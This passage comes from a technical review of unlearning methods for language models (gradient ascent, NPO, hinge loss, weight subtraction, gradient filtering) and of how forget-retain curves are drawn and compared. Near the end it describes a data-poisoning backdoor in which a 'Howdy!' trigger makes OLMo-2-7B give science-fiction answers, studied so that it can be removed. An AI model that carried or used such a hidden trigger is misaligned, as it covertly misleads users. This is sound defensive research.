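The two retain terms, prediction loss and KL divergence, do little until gradient ascent has damaged the model. The original model already fits the retain set well, so the gradient of the prediction loss is small at first. The gradient of the KL term is exactly zero at the first step, because the new model and the original are still identical. This delay may be why some TOFU runs lost utility sharply before recovering it. Both terms are also computed only on the retained examples sampled during training. In TOFU's 1% task, the original baselines sampled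 40 of the 3,960 retained examples per epoch.

The retain term's pull grows with the damage, but ascent can still outweigh it because the objective lets a higher forget loss offset a higher retain loss. In an invented example with $\lambda = 1$, a model with a forget loss of 3 and a retain loss of 0.1 scores −2.9. A ruined model with a forget loss of 100 and a retain loss of 50 scores −50, which is better because lower scores are better. Setting $\lambda = 5$ reverses that ranking, but a model with losses of 1,000 and 100 would then score −500 and beat both. A larger weight raises the forget loss needed to offset a given retain loss, but it doesn't limit how much retain loss can be offset.

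On TOFU's 1% task, Zhang and colleagues found that ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then declined drastically, with or without a retain loss. Retain terms do better when the run stops early. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024) returned to the task of making GPT-Neo forget 32 passages, with Jang and colleagues' stopping rule. They used WikiText as the retain set and measured perplexity on held-out text from the Pile.

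| GPT-Neo size | Original | Ascent | Ascent with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.8 | 577.8 | 54.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.5 | 15.8 | 10.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.4 | 17.9 | 17.9 |

The retain loss prevented most of the damage in the smallest model and made no difference in the largest. The ascent models' scores on the other tests exactly match those of Jang and colleagues, so they probably come from their earlier runs. The last two columns may therefore differ in more than the retain loss.

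Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, combine the prediction losses on the retain and forget sets, $L_R$ and $L_F$, as $c\,L_R - (1-c)\,L_F$, with a weight $c$ between 0 and 1. Setting $c = 0$ gives plain ascent, and $c = 1$ gives ordinary training on the retain set. For any value in between, a model that minimises the combination is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other model improves one loss without worsening the other. Varying $c$ could therefore trace a whole forget-retain curve. Jin and colleagues add that this applies only to the global minimum, which training may not reach, and that a Pareto-optimal model can be useless, for example one that still remembers everything. If $L_F$ can rise without limit with little increase in $L_R$, the combination has no minimum, so the result does not apply to any model.

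### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues put the bound in the forget term itself. They started from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people prefer. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats each forget answer as the rejected half of a pair and leaves out the preferred half. Let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_0(y \mid x)$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

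$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. Its gradient is the ascent gradient with a weight $W$ on each example:

$$W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

At the start $r = 1$, so $W = 1$ and NPO takes the same step as ascent. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the answer's probability has fallen by a factor of ten billion. Then $r^\beta = (10^{-10})^{0.1} = 0.1$, and the weight is $0.2/1.1$, or about 0.18. The table gives the weight for other cases.

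| Fall in the answer's probability | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 100,000 times | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.00002 |
| 10 billion times | 0.89 | 0.18 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10²⁰ times | 0.77 | 0.02 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The weights in the left-hand column stay close to 1, and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent as $\beta$ goes to zero. For small $\beta$, $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ is approximately $\log 2 + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log r$, so the loss is approximately $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \log r$. The first term is constant, and $\log r$ differs from the answer's log probability only by another constant.

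The factor of ten billion applies to the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. It lowers the typical token's probability from 0.95 to 0.60 in a 50-token answer, but to below 0.01 in a five-token answer. NPO's updates therefore weaken much earlier on long answers than on short ones. SimNPO, a later variant that Xiao and colleagues also test, divides the log probability by the length of the text and drops the comparison with the original model.

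The NPO loss cannot go below zero, but it approaches zero only as the answer's probability does, so NPO has no exact stopping point either. It slows to the logarithmic rate given in the theorem on logistic regression. If the distance moved after $t$ steps grows like $\log(1 + t)$, going from a thousand steps to a million doubles the distance for NPO but multiplies it by a thousand for gradient ascent.

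The theorem assumes plain gradient steps, and AdamW's rescaling partly undoes the slowdown. With the usual settings, AdamW's running average of squared gradients covers about a thousand updates, more than a TOFU run contains, so the steps still shrink as the gradients weaken. In a much longer run, the average would shrink too, and the steps would grow back towards the full learning rate. Even then, the weighting would make answers the model has already forgotten count for less than those not yet forgotten, and the forget term count for less against a retain term.

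### NPO on artificial data and on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues first compared the methods on the small artificial classification task where ascent had moved the model away from the retrained reference on the retain set. The distance between the model's predictions and the reference's started at 1.70 on the forget set and 0.02 on the retain set. Every method brought the forget distance below 0.005 except one that trained on coin-flip labels for the forget examples. The retain distance still diverged when a retain loss was added to ascent, but it rose slowly and levelled off under NPO with a retain loss.

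The team also plotted the two distances against each other over the whole run. NPO with a retain loss gave the best curve, followed by NPO alone and then ascent alone. Lowering $\beta$ moved NPO's curve towards ascent's, as expected from the limit. In this experiment, NPO's advantage therefore holds along the trade-off curve, although the model is very small.

On TOFU, the main plots show one point per method, taken at the epoch with the highest forget quality and averaged over five seeds. With a 1% forget set, three versions of NPO had nearly perfect forget quality. At 5%, only NPO-based methods exceeded the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss exceeded it while keeping most of the model's utility. Choosing the best epoch probably favours ascent more than NPO, because ascent peaks briefly while NPO plateaus after several epochs. The models' answers also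 differed, and NPO with a retain loss produced fluent sentences with wrong details, much as a retrained reference does.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 5 in the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose up to a weight of 2 and then fell. There was no trade-off between 0 and 2 because forget quality is higher when the model resembles a reference that answers in normal sentences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while NPO removes the facts. Beyond 2, the forget term probably becomes too weak. AdamW's updates depend on the ratio between the terms, and raising the retain weight from 2 to 5 cuts NPO's share of the total weight from a third to a sixth.

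The best retain weight also depends on the share of authors to be forgotten. When the task was to forget 50% of the authors, the default setting reached a forget quality of only about 0.001, but a retain weight of 5 raised it above 0.05 with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same at 90%, where the run is mostly ordinary training on the 20 remaining authors.

Later comparisons are less favourable to NPO. Huang and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.0068 for NPO on Llama-2-7B and 0.0143 for plain ascent. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.0030 for NPO with a retain loss and 0.0068 for ascent, on the 1% forget set. With 40 questions, a difference of that size corresponds to a single question. In both papers, NPO's word overlap with the true answers stayed above the reference's 0.41, at 0.46 and 0.50, so these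 runs probably unlearned too little to match the reference. If so, unlearning strength is the main reason NPO looks near-perfect in one paper and worse than ascent in two others.

### Other changes to the forget term

The inverted hinge loss of Cha and colleagues sets its bound token by token. If $p_y$ is the probability of the correct token and $p_*$ that of the most likely wrong one, the loss is

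$$L_{IHL} = 1 + p_y - p_*$$

The hinge loss always lies between 0 and 2. A training step pushes the correct token's logit down with strength $p_y(1 - p_y + p_*)$, where $p_y$ is the correct token's probability and $p_*$ is the runner-up's. The factor $p_y$ makes this push fade as the correct token becomes unlikely. In the earlier example of forgetting that Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, the push would be 0.14 when "Lisbon" has probability 0.90, and 0.43 when its probability is 0.42. At probability 0.002, the push would be only 0.004, compared with 0.998 under gradient ascent. The loss also pushes the logit of the runner-up, "Porto", up with strength $p_*(1 + p_y - p_*)$, which fades as the probability of "Porto" approaches one.

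The logits of all other tokens change in proportion to $p_y - p_*$, so they rise slightly while the correct token leads and fall once it has lost the lead. (The paper's formula for these tokens has an extra −1, which appears to be an error because the changes to all the logits must sum to zero.) The loss is lowest when the model gives the runner-up all the probability. A retrained reference model would more likely spread its probability over several cities, so fully minimising this loss would not reproduce it.

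Cha and colleagues combined the hinge loss with the retain loss on GPT-Neo. After unlearning, perplexity on the Pile was 18.1, 11.0 and 10.7 for the three model sizes, each within about half a point of the original. The smallest model's dialogue score was 10.3, compared with 9.4 before unlearning and 5.9 after gradient ascent with a retain loss. Every run stopped at the same forgetting criterion, so the results compare the methods at only one, roughly equal level of forgetting.

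The results were weaker when the team trained only a small set of added weights, an efficient technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). After 20 epochs of the hinge loss, the 1.3-billion-parameter model still predicted 44.6% of the forget tokens correctly, compared with about 30% at the end of successful runs. Cha and colleagues solved this by initialising the added weights from the parts of the model that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, which brought the same model to 29.6% in 13 epochs.

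The TOFU plots show forget quality against utility after each epoch, for two models, three forget sets and four LoRA sizes. With the hinge loss, forget quality rose with almost no change in utility, while gradient ascent with a retain loss drifted towards low utility on the 5% and 10% sets. Each curve shows the trade-off at several points, but only the length of training varies along it. In some 10% runs on Llama-2-7B, the faster version of the hinge method came close to the maximum forget quality and then got worse as training continued, so a bounded loss can still push a model past the reference.

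Pang and colleagues' smoothed gradient ascent (October 2025) keeps the forget loss unbounded and adds training on safe answers. For each forget example, they select similar examples from the retain set or have a language model write some. With $K-1$ of these safe examples, a smoothing rate $s$ gives the forget example a weight of $-(1 - s\frac{K-1}{K})$ and each safe example a weight of $-\frac{s}{K}$, where a negative weight means ascent. Setting $s = 0$ gives plain ascent. With one safe example and $s = -4$, the weights are −3 for the forget example and +2 for the safe one. The weights always add up to −1, so ascent outweighs ordinary training at every setting.

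The team tested nine smoothing rates from −8 to 0.8 on TOFU's 1% task. On OPT-2.7B, forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.40 at the best settings, corresponding to a drop in the gap from twelve questions in 40 to eight. On Phi-1.5 the gap narrowed by one question, and on Llama-2-7B no smoothing rate beat plain ascent. Using safe answers written by GPT-4o-mini raised Llama's best score to 0.27 but lowered Phi's to 0.0068.

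Elsewhere the method left models badly damaged. On MUSE News, its score for retained knowledge was 1.95, compared with 55.0 for the reference, but the paper counts this as a pass because it requires only a nonzero score. When OPT-2.7B was trained to forget a Harry Potter novel, the lowest perplexity in the paper's main comparison was about 670,000, compared with 15.6 for the original model. At a smoothing rate of −0.2, the model received the best possible forgetting score, but its perplexity was 6 × 10⁷².

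### Forgetting without a reversed gradient

Huang and colleagues avoid ascent by training in the opposite direction. In a paper from February 2026, they first train the model to memorise the forget set even more strongly, with a KL term to hold its predictions on the retain set steady. They then start from the original weights $\theta_0$ and move away from the memorising model's weights $\theta_{mem}$:

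$$\theta_{forget} = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_0 - \theta_{mem})$$

This is the subtraction that Ilharco and colleagues used on GPT-2, with a retain term added. The training loss has a lower bound, and $\alpha$ sets how far the weights move. $\alpha$ is applied only after training, so one run gives a whole forget-retain curve. Huang and colleagues computed the weights for five values of $\alpha$ in 4.7 seconds. The results on MUSE News were as follows:

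| Model | Verbatim memorisation | Knowledge memorisation | Privacy leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| α = 0.5 | 36.5 | 38.6 | −93.1 | 56.2 |
| α = 1 | 27.7 | 29.4 | −58.8 | 55.6 |
| α = 2 | 18.2 | 19.8 | −32.0 | 55.2 |
| α = 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | −19.8 | 54.9 |
| α = 8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 35.8 | 49.5 |

Utility hardly changes up to $\alpha = 4$, whereas gradient ascent reduces it to zero. But no single value of $\alpha$ matches the reference on every metric. Interpolating between the rows gives a match at about 0.8 for knowledge memorisation, 1.7 for verbatim memorisation and 5.4 for privacy leakage. At $\alpha = 4$, the default used by Huang and colleagues, the model's continuations of forget articles share almost no words with the true text. As with gradient ascent's zeros on MUSE, this suggests broken output, but here the damage seems confined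 to the forget set, so the forgetting is selective but also excessive (over-unlearning).

On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, forget quality rose from 0.015 at $\alpha = 0.5$ to 0.063 at $\alpha = 4$, then fell to 0.032 at $\alpha = 8$. Only $\alpha = 4$ narrowly passed the threshold. Utility stayed between 0.63 and 0.65, but word overlap on the retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.90. Huang and colleagues also compared the method with ascent and NPO over a range of loss weights and found that it performed best and varied least.

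In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) replace the forget answers with the model's own output. The model generates several answers to each forget question. They draw one at random, favouring those that share few words with the original model's answer, and train the model on it in the ordinary way, alongside a retain loss. They call this partial model collapse, where "collapse" means the intended narrowing of the model's answers to the forget questions, not a general loss of ability.

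Suppose the model gives the old answer 90% of the time. If it generates five answers and the draw always picks a different answer when there is one, the chance of training on a different answer is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41%. If the model learned this new proportion perfectly, the chance would rise to 93% in the next round. Scholten and colleagues prove that such a process converges on the answers with the highest reward, provided that the original model gives them nonzero probability and each round of training is exact. The loss is bounded, and the gradient shrinks as the model settles on its new answers.

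Their comparison covers more settings than any other here. They tried 100 configurations of each method on TOFU's 10% task, with five seeds for two of the three models, and plotted the best combinations of forgetting and utility. Partial model collapse had the best frontier on all three models. But their forgetting score is highest when answers share no words with the truth, while a retrained reference model's answers share about 40%. The score is also almost the same measure that the method uses to select its training answers. Some of the resulting models hallucinated, some gave refusals such as "The answer is not available", and some produced gibberish. The frontier therefore shows that the method suppresses answers with little loss of utility, but it doesn't show that the method comes closer to the reference.

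### Filtering the forget gradient

Another approach keeps ascent, or any other forget loss, and changes how its gradient combines with the retain gradient. Jin and colleagues scale both gradients to length one, then subtract the forget gradient from the retain gradient. A small enough step then lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss, unless the two gradients point in exactly the same direction. With scaling alone, the forget gradient would never shrink, but the method also sets the learning rate automatically, and by its formula the rate shrinks as the retain gradient does. In a plot for Phi-1.5 on TOFU, Jin and colleagues compare one result of this method with the curve that ordinary combinations trace as $c$ varies. This is fairer than comparing one result from each method, though the plot doesn't show a curve for the new method.

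SAGO, which Xiao and colleagues published in April 2026, compares the forget and retain gradients weight by weight. It uses only the retain gradient where the two have opposite signs, and only the forget gradient elsewhere. PCGrad, an older method, removes the part of the forget gradient that directly opposes the retain gradient and adds the rest to the retain gradient. For example, if two weights have a retain gradient of (2, −1) and a forget gradient of (−3, −4), PCGrad gives (−0.2, −5.4), which still moves the first weight against the retain gradient. SAGO gives (2, −4), which has the same sign as the retain gradient for both weights.

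This guarantee depends on how accurate the retain gradient is. Early in a run the model fits the retain data well, so many of the gradient's signs may come from noise in the batch, and where the signs agree, the forget gradient is applied at full strength. The measured gains are still large. On WMDP's biosecurity task, ascent with a retain loss and PCGrad kept an MMLU accuracy of 53.0%, close to the 54.1% with SAGO, so most of the benefit came from filtering conflicts rather than from the choice of filter. On the cybersecurity task, SAGO removed 94% of the above-chance accuracy and left MMLU within 0.1 points of the original model's score.

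The paper's main results include only one setting per method, which is enough to compare two methods when one improves both scores. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, adding SAGO to ascent with a retain loss lowered the forget score from 10.7 to 3.9 and raised the score on related facts from 15.5 to 32.1. Adding SAGO to SimNPO raised the score on related facts from 44.9 to 56.9, but also raised the forget score from 9.0 to 12.9. The two SimNPO results could lie on the same trade-off curve, and a gentler SimNPO run without SAGO might have matched the result with it.

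### Does a vanishing push just stop early?

A bounded loss may avoid collapse only because it stops forgetting sooner. Wang and colleagues described their reweighting of ascent as a kind of early stopping, and some results for NPO fit this view. In Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity runs, NPO without a retain loss removed half of the above-chance accuracy on the targeted questions and a fifth of the above-chance MMLU score, while ascent removed nearly all of both. On biosecurity, NPO forgot as much as ascent and did nearly as much damage, removing 95% of the above-chance targeted accuracy and 83% of the above-chance MMLU score.

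In the artificial experiment, NPO and ascent follow different curves, so slower movement is not the whole explanation. If it were, stopping ascent at the right step would give the same model as NPO. On TOFU's 5% task, NPO passed a threshold that ascent did not reach at any check, though ascent may have reached it between checks. A likely reason is that NPO weakens its updates on each answer separately, while early stopping ends updates on all answers at once.

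The more basic reply is that matching the reference requires only a bounded change, because the reference gives the forgotten answers a lower but nonzero probability. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a moderate KL divergence from the original model on the forget set, as under NPO, is preferable to the exploding divergence under ascent, because the model still writes fluently. This reply is weaker for hazardous knowledge, where there is normally no reference to match. It also leaves open whether the suppressed knowledge is still in the weights.

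NPO can also lower probabilities too far. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU questions into multiple-choice form and found that, after NPO, the correct option was often the least likely one, so an attacker could find the answer by picking that option. They also found that, on unrelated Wikipedia text, an NPO model gave words that occur in the forget set a probability 0.12 lower on average than a model trained only on the retain set did.

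NPO's weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen below the original model's, not on how close it is to the reference's. Suppose the original model gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.95 and the reference gives it 0.40. With $\beta = 0.1$, when the model reaches the reference's level, the weight is still 79% of its initial value for an answer of five tokens, 30% for one of 20 tokens and 3% for one of 50. At this setting, unlearning would therefore tend to push short answers below the reference's level and stall before long answers reach it.

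## How should a forget-retain curve be drawn and compared?

A forget-retain curve can show whether one method forgets more than another for the same loss of retained ability, which a single operating point cannot. The comparison is fair only if researchers tuned every method equally hard and drew the same kind of curve for each. Papers draw three kinds of curve that look much alike: the path of one run, a sweep over unlearning strengths, and the Pareto frontier.

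### Paths, sweeps and frontiers

A path joins the checkpoints of one training run in order, as in the original TOFU plots. All its points share one learning rate and one set of loss weights, so it shows what happens as training continues and where the run should have stopped.

A sweep joins the end points of several runs that differ in one setting, such as the weight of the retain term. It shows how much the result depends on that setting.

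The Pareto frontier pools points from any source and keeps only those that no other point beats on both axes. It shows the best trade-offs anyone found, but not how hard they were to find. When a path doubles back, as the zigzag runs on TOFU did, the frontier drops every point that was worse on both axes, and even a random scatter of points has a tidy frontier. A frontier should be drawn in steps, because a straight line between two points suggests models that nobody trained.

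Training loss can't replace measuring the points on the curve. *UnlearningSoup* compared training loss with test results for a one-billion-parameter Llama on TOFU's 10% task. As the weights moved away from the original model, the loss changed steadily in one direction, but a combined score for forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

### Collecting the points

For each method, the experimenter should vary the learning rate, the number of steps and the loss weights widely enough to produce results from almost no forgetting to obvious damage. Saving a checkpoint every few updates adds no training time and avoids what happened on MUSE, where gradient ascent collapsed the model before the first evaluation.

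Every method needs the same tuning effort because adding points to a frontier can only improve it. Suppose two methods are equally good at every setting and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.03. On average, the best of five runs will beat the true score by about 0.035 and the best of 100 by about 0.075, so the method with more runs will look better even though the two are equally good.

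Methods given the same number of runs can use different amounts of computation. In the timings from *UnlearningSoup*, one NPO run on the small Llama took 20.5 minutes, while one run of gradient ascent with a retain loss took 10.5. A paper should state whether it held the number of runs or the amount of computation equal.

Every plot should show the untouched model, where nothing has been forgotten, and the retrained reference, which is the target. Without the reference, a reader can't tell whether the lowest forget score is the best result or a sign of over-unlearning. WMDP has no such reference, so the plot can mark chance accuracy instead, as long as the caption says that this is a chosen target.

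Researchers should repeat each run with several seeds and plot each seed separately. If one seed produces a sound model and another produces a collapsed one, averaging their coordinates gives a point that represents a moderately damaged model, which neither run produced.

A paper should not report scores on the same data it used to choose a checkpoint. One way to avoid this is to split the evaluation questions by author or topic before unlearning, choose the unlearning strength on one half, and report results on the other. The evaluation should also use retained examples that the method didn't train on. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) sets aside 400 such examples from TOFU.

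### Two methods that swap places

This example uses invented numbers to compare two unlearning methods, each run at four strengths. The forget gap is the distance in percentage points between the model's score on the forget questions and the retrained reference's score, so zero is ideal. Retained ability is the percentage of other questions the model answers correctly. Before unlearning, the model has a forget gap of 50 and a retained ability of 80, while the reference has a gap of 0 and the same retained ability.

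| Strength | A: forget gap | A: retained | B: forget gap | B: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 78 | 28 | 79 |
| 2 | 22 | 74 | 16 | 77 |
| 3 | 12 | 60 | 10 | 74 |
| 4 | 4 | 35 | 8 | 70 |

If a paper compares the methods, each at its best forget score, A does better, with a gap of 4 against B's 8. If it compares them at a retained score of 74, B does better, with a gap of 10 against A's 22. The models and measurements are the same in both comparisons.

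The joint frontier contains all four points from B but only the last point from A, because B beats A's other three points on both axes. A is better only for someone who would accept a model that has lost more than half of its retained score. A table of the forget gap at two or three levels of retained ability would show this without a plot.

### Equalising retained ability by mixing weights

In practice, two methods rarely have checkpoints at exactly the same level of retained ability. Wang and colleagues, whose first author also led the study that introduced the G-effect, bring them to the same level after training. They mix the original weights $\theta_0$ with the unlearned weights $\theta_u$:

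$$\theta_{mix} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_u$$

The averaged model is the original at $\alpha = 0$ and the unlearned one at $\alpha = 1$. For each method, the team searches for the largest $\alpha$ that keeps 95% of the original retained score for Phi-1.5, or 90% for Llama-2-7B, and then compares only the forget scores. Ilharco and colleagues had used the same kind of averaging to restore image classifiers ruined by gradient ascent.

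Both scores are extraction strengths. The experimenter gives the model a question and the first $k$ tokens of the true answer, and finds the smallest $k$ from which the model completes the rest exactly. The score is one minus the share of the answer that those $k$ tokens make up. If the model needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 0.75. Good unlearning gives a low score on the forget set and a high score on the retain set. Wang and colleagues chose this measure because, of the five they tested, it gave the most consistent scores before and after attempts to recover the forgotten material.

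The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% task. The original model scores 0.83 on retained data and 0.77 on the forget set. NPO includes a KL retain term here.

| Method | Retained, unmixed | Forget, unmixed | Retained, mixed | Forget, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Ascent with KL term | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
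| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, plain ascent ties for the best forget score. After mixing, it has the worst, because nearly all of its forgetting disappears once the model works again. But across two models and three forget-set sizes, ascent has a lower, and so better, mixed forget score than NPO in three of the six cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that ascent wins these cases by overfitting to the exact wording, since it can do worse on paraphrased answers. That explanation fits both wins on Phi-1.5 but not the win on Llama-2-7B with the 1% forget set, where ascent also scores better on the paraphrases, at 0.02 against 0.17.

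The same experiments show how much unequal tuning could distort a comparison. These are mixed forget scores for the same model and task at different weights of the retain term:

| Retain weight | Ascent with KL term | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Tuning only ascent could give a reported result of 0.10 against 0.61, and tuning only NPO could give 0.04 against 0.69. The difference between the two methods at their best settings is much smaller than either of these gaps.

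### Objections to mixing

Mixing takes little compute, needs no further training and works with any method that changes the weights. A developer could also deploy the mixed model, so it is a real operating point and not just a statistical correction. Wang and colleagues argue that tuning cannot replace mixing because results are so sensitive to the settings that even intensive tuning often failed to restore enough retained ability.

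However, their retained scores are only roughly equal. Keeping 90% of 0.83 requires a score of at least 0.745, but four of the six methods compared on the 5% task fall below that. Plain ascent retains 0.78 while NPO retains only 0.72, which probably makes plain ascent's forget score look worse than it would at equal retention. The search procedure could be the cause, because as written it returns the last value of $\alpha$ it tried, whether or not that value met the requirement. Some NPO settings score 0.00 on retained data after mixing, which should be impossible because a small enough $\alpha$ always recovers the original model.

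Mixing also tests only the straight line between two sets of weights. A gentler run of the same method might reach weights off that line that give a better trade-off. Mixing would then underrate the method, and the comparison would partly reflect how well each method's changes work when scaled down.

A single retention threshold also gives only one operating point per method. Wang and colleagues report that the ranking on the 5% task stayed the same when they changed the threshold, but two curves could cross on another task. Plotting the scores for every value of $\alpha$ would show whether the curves cross, and it would take little extra work.

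The most serious objection is that the team deliberately left out measures that need a retrained reference model and treated a lower forget score as always better. Even at equal retained ability, this rewards a method for pushing its forget score below the reference model's.

### What a perplexity cap decides

Another way to control for damage is to exclude any model whose retained ability falls below a fixed limit. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (Khan, Sarwar and colleagues, August 2026) did this using perplexity on answers from the retain set. A perplexity of 1 is perfect, 10 means the model gives the correct token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 10%, and 79 means about 1.3%.

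GraphSU extends forgetting to training examples that are related to the forget set and might reveal the answers. Its evaluation measures forgetting by soft leakage, the share of test prompts on which the model's answer is very close in meaning to the forgotten one. With GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, four methods are on the frontier for removing complete answers from TOFU. GRU adjusts the gradients to reduce conflict between forgetting and retention, and SELU is based on the energy of the model's outputs.

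| Method | Soft leakage | Retain perplexity | Has the lowest leakage if the cap is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 99.88% | 1.24 | 1.24 to 1.29 |
| SELU | 92.88% | 1.29 | 1.29 to 3.27 |
| GraphSU | 46.83% | 3.27 | 3.27 to 79.11 |
| GRU | 38.13% | 79.11 | 79.11 or higher |

GRU leaks least, but at a perplexity so high that the model is close to useless. Khan and colleagues cap perplexity at 10, which puts GraphSU first, as would any cap between 5 and 50. They call the cap a practical guardrail, not a universal standard, and also publish the frontier without it.

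The perplexity cap doesn't catch every kind of damage. When the task was to remove only part of an answer, GraphSU without its graph passed with a perplexity of 7.90, but its written answers to retained questions had a word-overlap score (F1) of only 3.2 out of 100, compared with 55.1 for the full method. In another run, the overall perplexity of 9.95 passed, but perplexity on the examples most closely related to the forget set was 11.54.

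A fixed perplexity cap is also stricter for some models than for others. With a three-billion-parameter Llama, no method exceeded a perplexity of 2, so the cap excluded nothing. GraphSU had by far the lowest leakage on complete answers, at 13%, but its perplexity was 1.96, while the other methods stayed at 1.30 or below. A cap set as a multiple of the untouched model's perplexity would transfer better between models.

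The main comparison omits the untouched model, and adding it changes the interpretation again. In a separate check on the same forget targets, Khan and colleagues measured the untouched model's leakage at 91.25%. Seven of the nine methods in the main comparison leaked more than that, so by this measure they had forgotten nothing. Ascent with a KL term also scored exactly the same as plain ascent in two of the three TOFU tasks, which suggests that the baselines received little tuning.

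The forget axis depends heavily on the test prompts. When another model wrote new questions about the same facts, GraphSU's soft leakage rose to 93.5%, compared with 96.2% without the graph. The gap was wider with a different detector (62% against 74%), but both gaps are much smaller than the one on the original prompts. All these results come from a single training seed.

### Presentation choices that mislead

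Choosing each method's checkpoint at peak forget quality, as Zhang and colleagues and Ji and colleagues did on TOFU, inflates the score. Forget quality is a p-value, so for a model that matches the reference, it is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1. One such checkpoint would score 0.50 on average, while the best of ten independent ones would average 0.91. The real inflation is smaller because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, but choosing the peak still favours methods that have more checkpoints or whose scores vary more between checkpoints.

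Axis scales can also change how a curve looks. In a hypothetical run, utility falls from 0.60 to 0.35 in five equal steps, and forget quality rises tenfold at each step, from 0.000001 to 0.1. On a logarithmic forget axis, the curve is a straight line, which suggests steady progress. On a linear axis, forget quality stays near zero until the last step and then jumps. If one panel uses a logarithmic scale and the next uses a linear one, readers cannot compare their slopes.

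Averaging scores can hide the loss of a whole skill. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares 12 methods on WMDP, using both multiple-choice and written-answer questions. On retained ability, NPO scores about as well as methods that alter activations, such as RMU, when the questions are multiple-choice, but substantially worse when they require written answers. Averaging the two formats would make this look like a mild overall loss.

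Comparisons also depend on how a summary score combines forgetting and retention. *UnlearningSoup* combines erasing quality $E$ and retention quality $R$ as $\sqrt{(E^2 + R^2)/2}$. On a ten-point scale, a model with 10 for erasing and 0 for retention would score 7.1, while a model with 6 for each would score 6. This formula rewards imbalance, whereas TOFU's harmonic mean penalizes it. For a three-billion-parameter Llama, ascent with a retain loss raised the overall score slightly, from 5.57 to 5.64, while the quality of the Llama's answers to the forget questions, as graded by a language model, fell from 6.25 to 0.05.

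### The choice of data moves the frontier

Comparisons usually hold the forget and retain sets fixed, but a developer who has only seen an unwanted output first has to find the training examples responsible for it. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested how much this selection matters in *Randomized Antipodal Search Done Right for Data Pareto Improvement of LLM Unlearning* (April 2026).

They fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public training data, on 52,000 ordinary instructions and 5,000 poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, the word "Howdy!" before an instruction triggers a science-fiction answer. They then tried to remove this behaviour using gradient ascent with a retain loss, changing only which examples went into the forget and retain sets and keeping the set sizes fixed. "Oracle" selection uses the true labels. RASLIK, their own method, puts an example in the forget set if its gradient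 points in roughly the same direction as the unwanted output's gradient, and in the retain set if it points the opposite way.

| Data selection | Forget score (lower is better) | Retain score (higher is better) | Average probability that an answer is not science fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.569 | 0.844 | 0.04 |
| Text similarity | 0.236 | 0.485 | 0.63 |
| Oracle | 0.239 | 0.418 | 0.87 |
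| RASLIK | 0.272 | 0.555 | 0.91 |

Both scores measure word overlap with the expected answers. RASLIK retained much more than oracle selection but forgot slightly less, so neither method is better on both axes. The two results could lie on the same curve, because each method was measured at only one operating point. Showing that better data shift the whole frontier outward would require a sweep of operating points for each choice of data.

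The size of chance variation also matters. The paper reports two sets of results for a smaller model, Pythia-2.8B, in what appears to be the same setting, and the retain score for oracle selection is 0.207 in one and 0.147 in the other. RASLIK's advantage of 0.137 over oracle selection on OLMo is more than twice that difference of 0.06, but many of the paper's other gaps are smaller than 0.06.

Liu and colleagues also summarise each result by its distance from perfect forgetting and retention, adjusted for how the two scores vary together across the methods tested. Random selection does slightly better than oracle selection on this measure (10.9 against 11.1), although it left the science-fiction behaviour almost unchanged. The adjustment depends on which methods are compared, so adding another baseline could change the order. Comparisons of unlearning methods should therefore use the same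 data for every method and report the forgetting and retention scores separately.

### Merging models instead of tuning again

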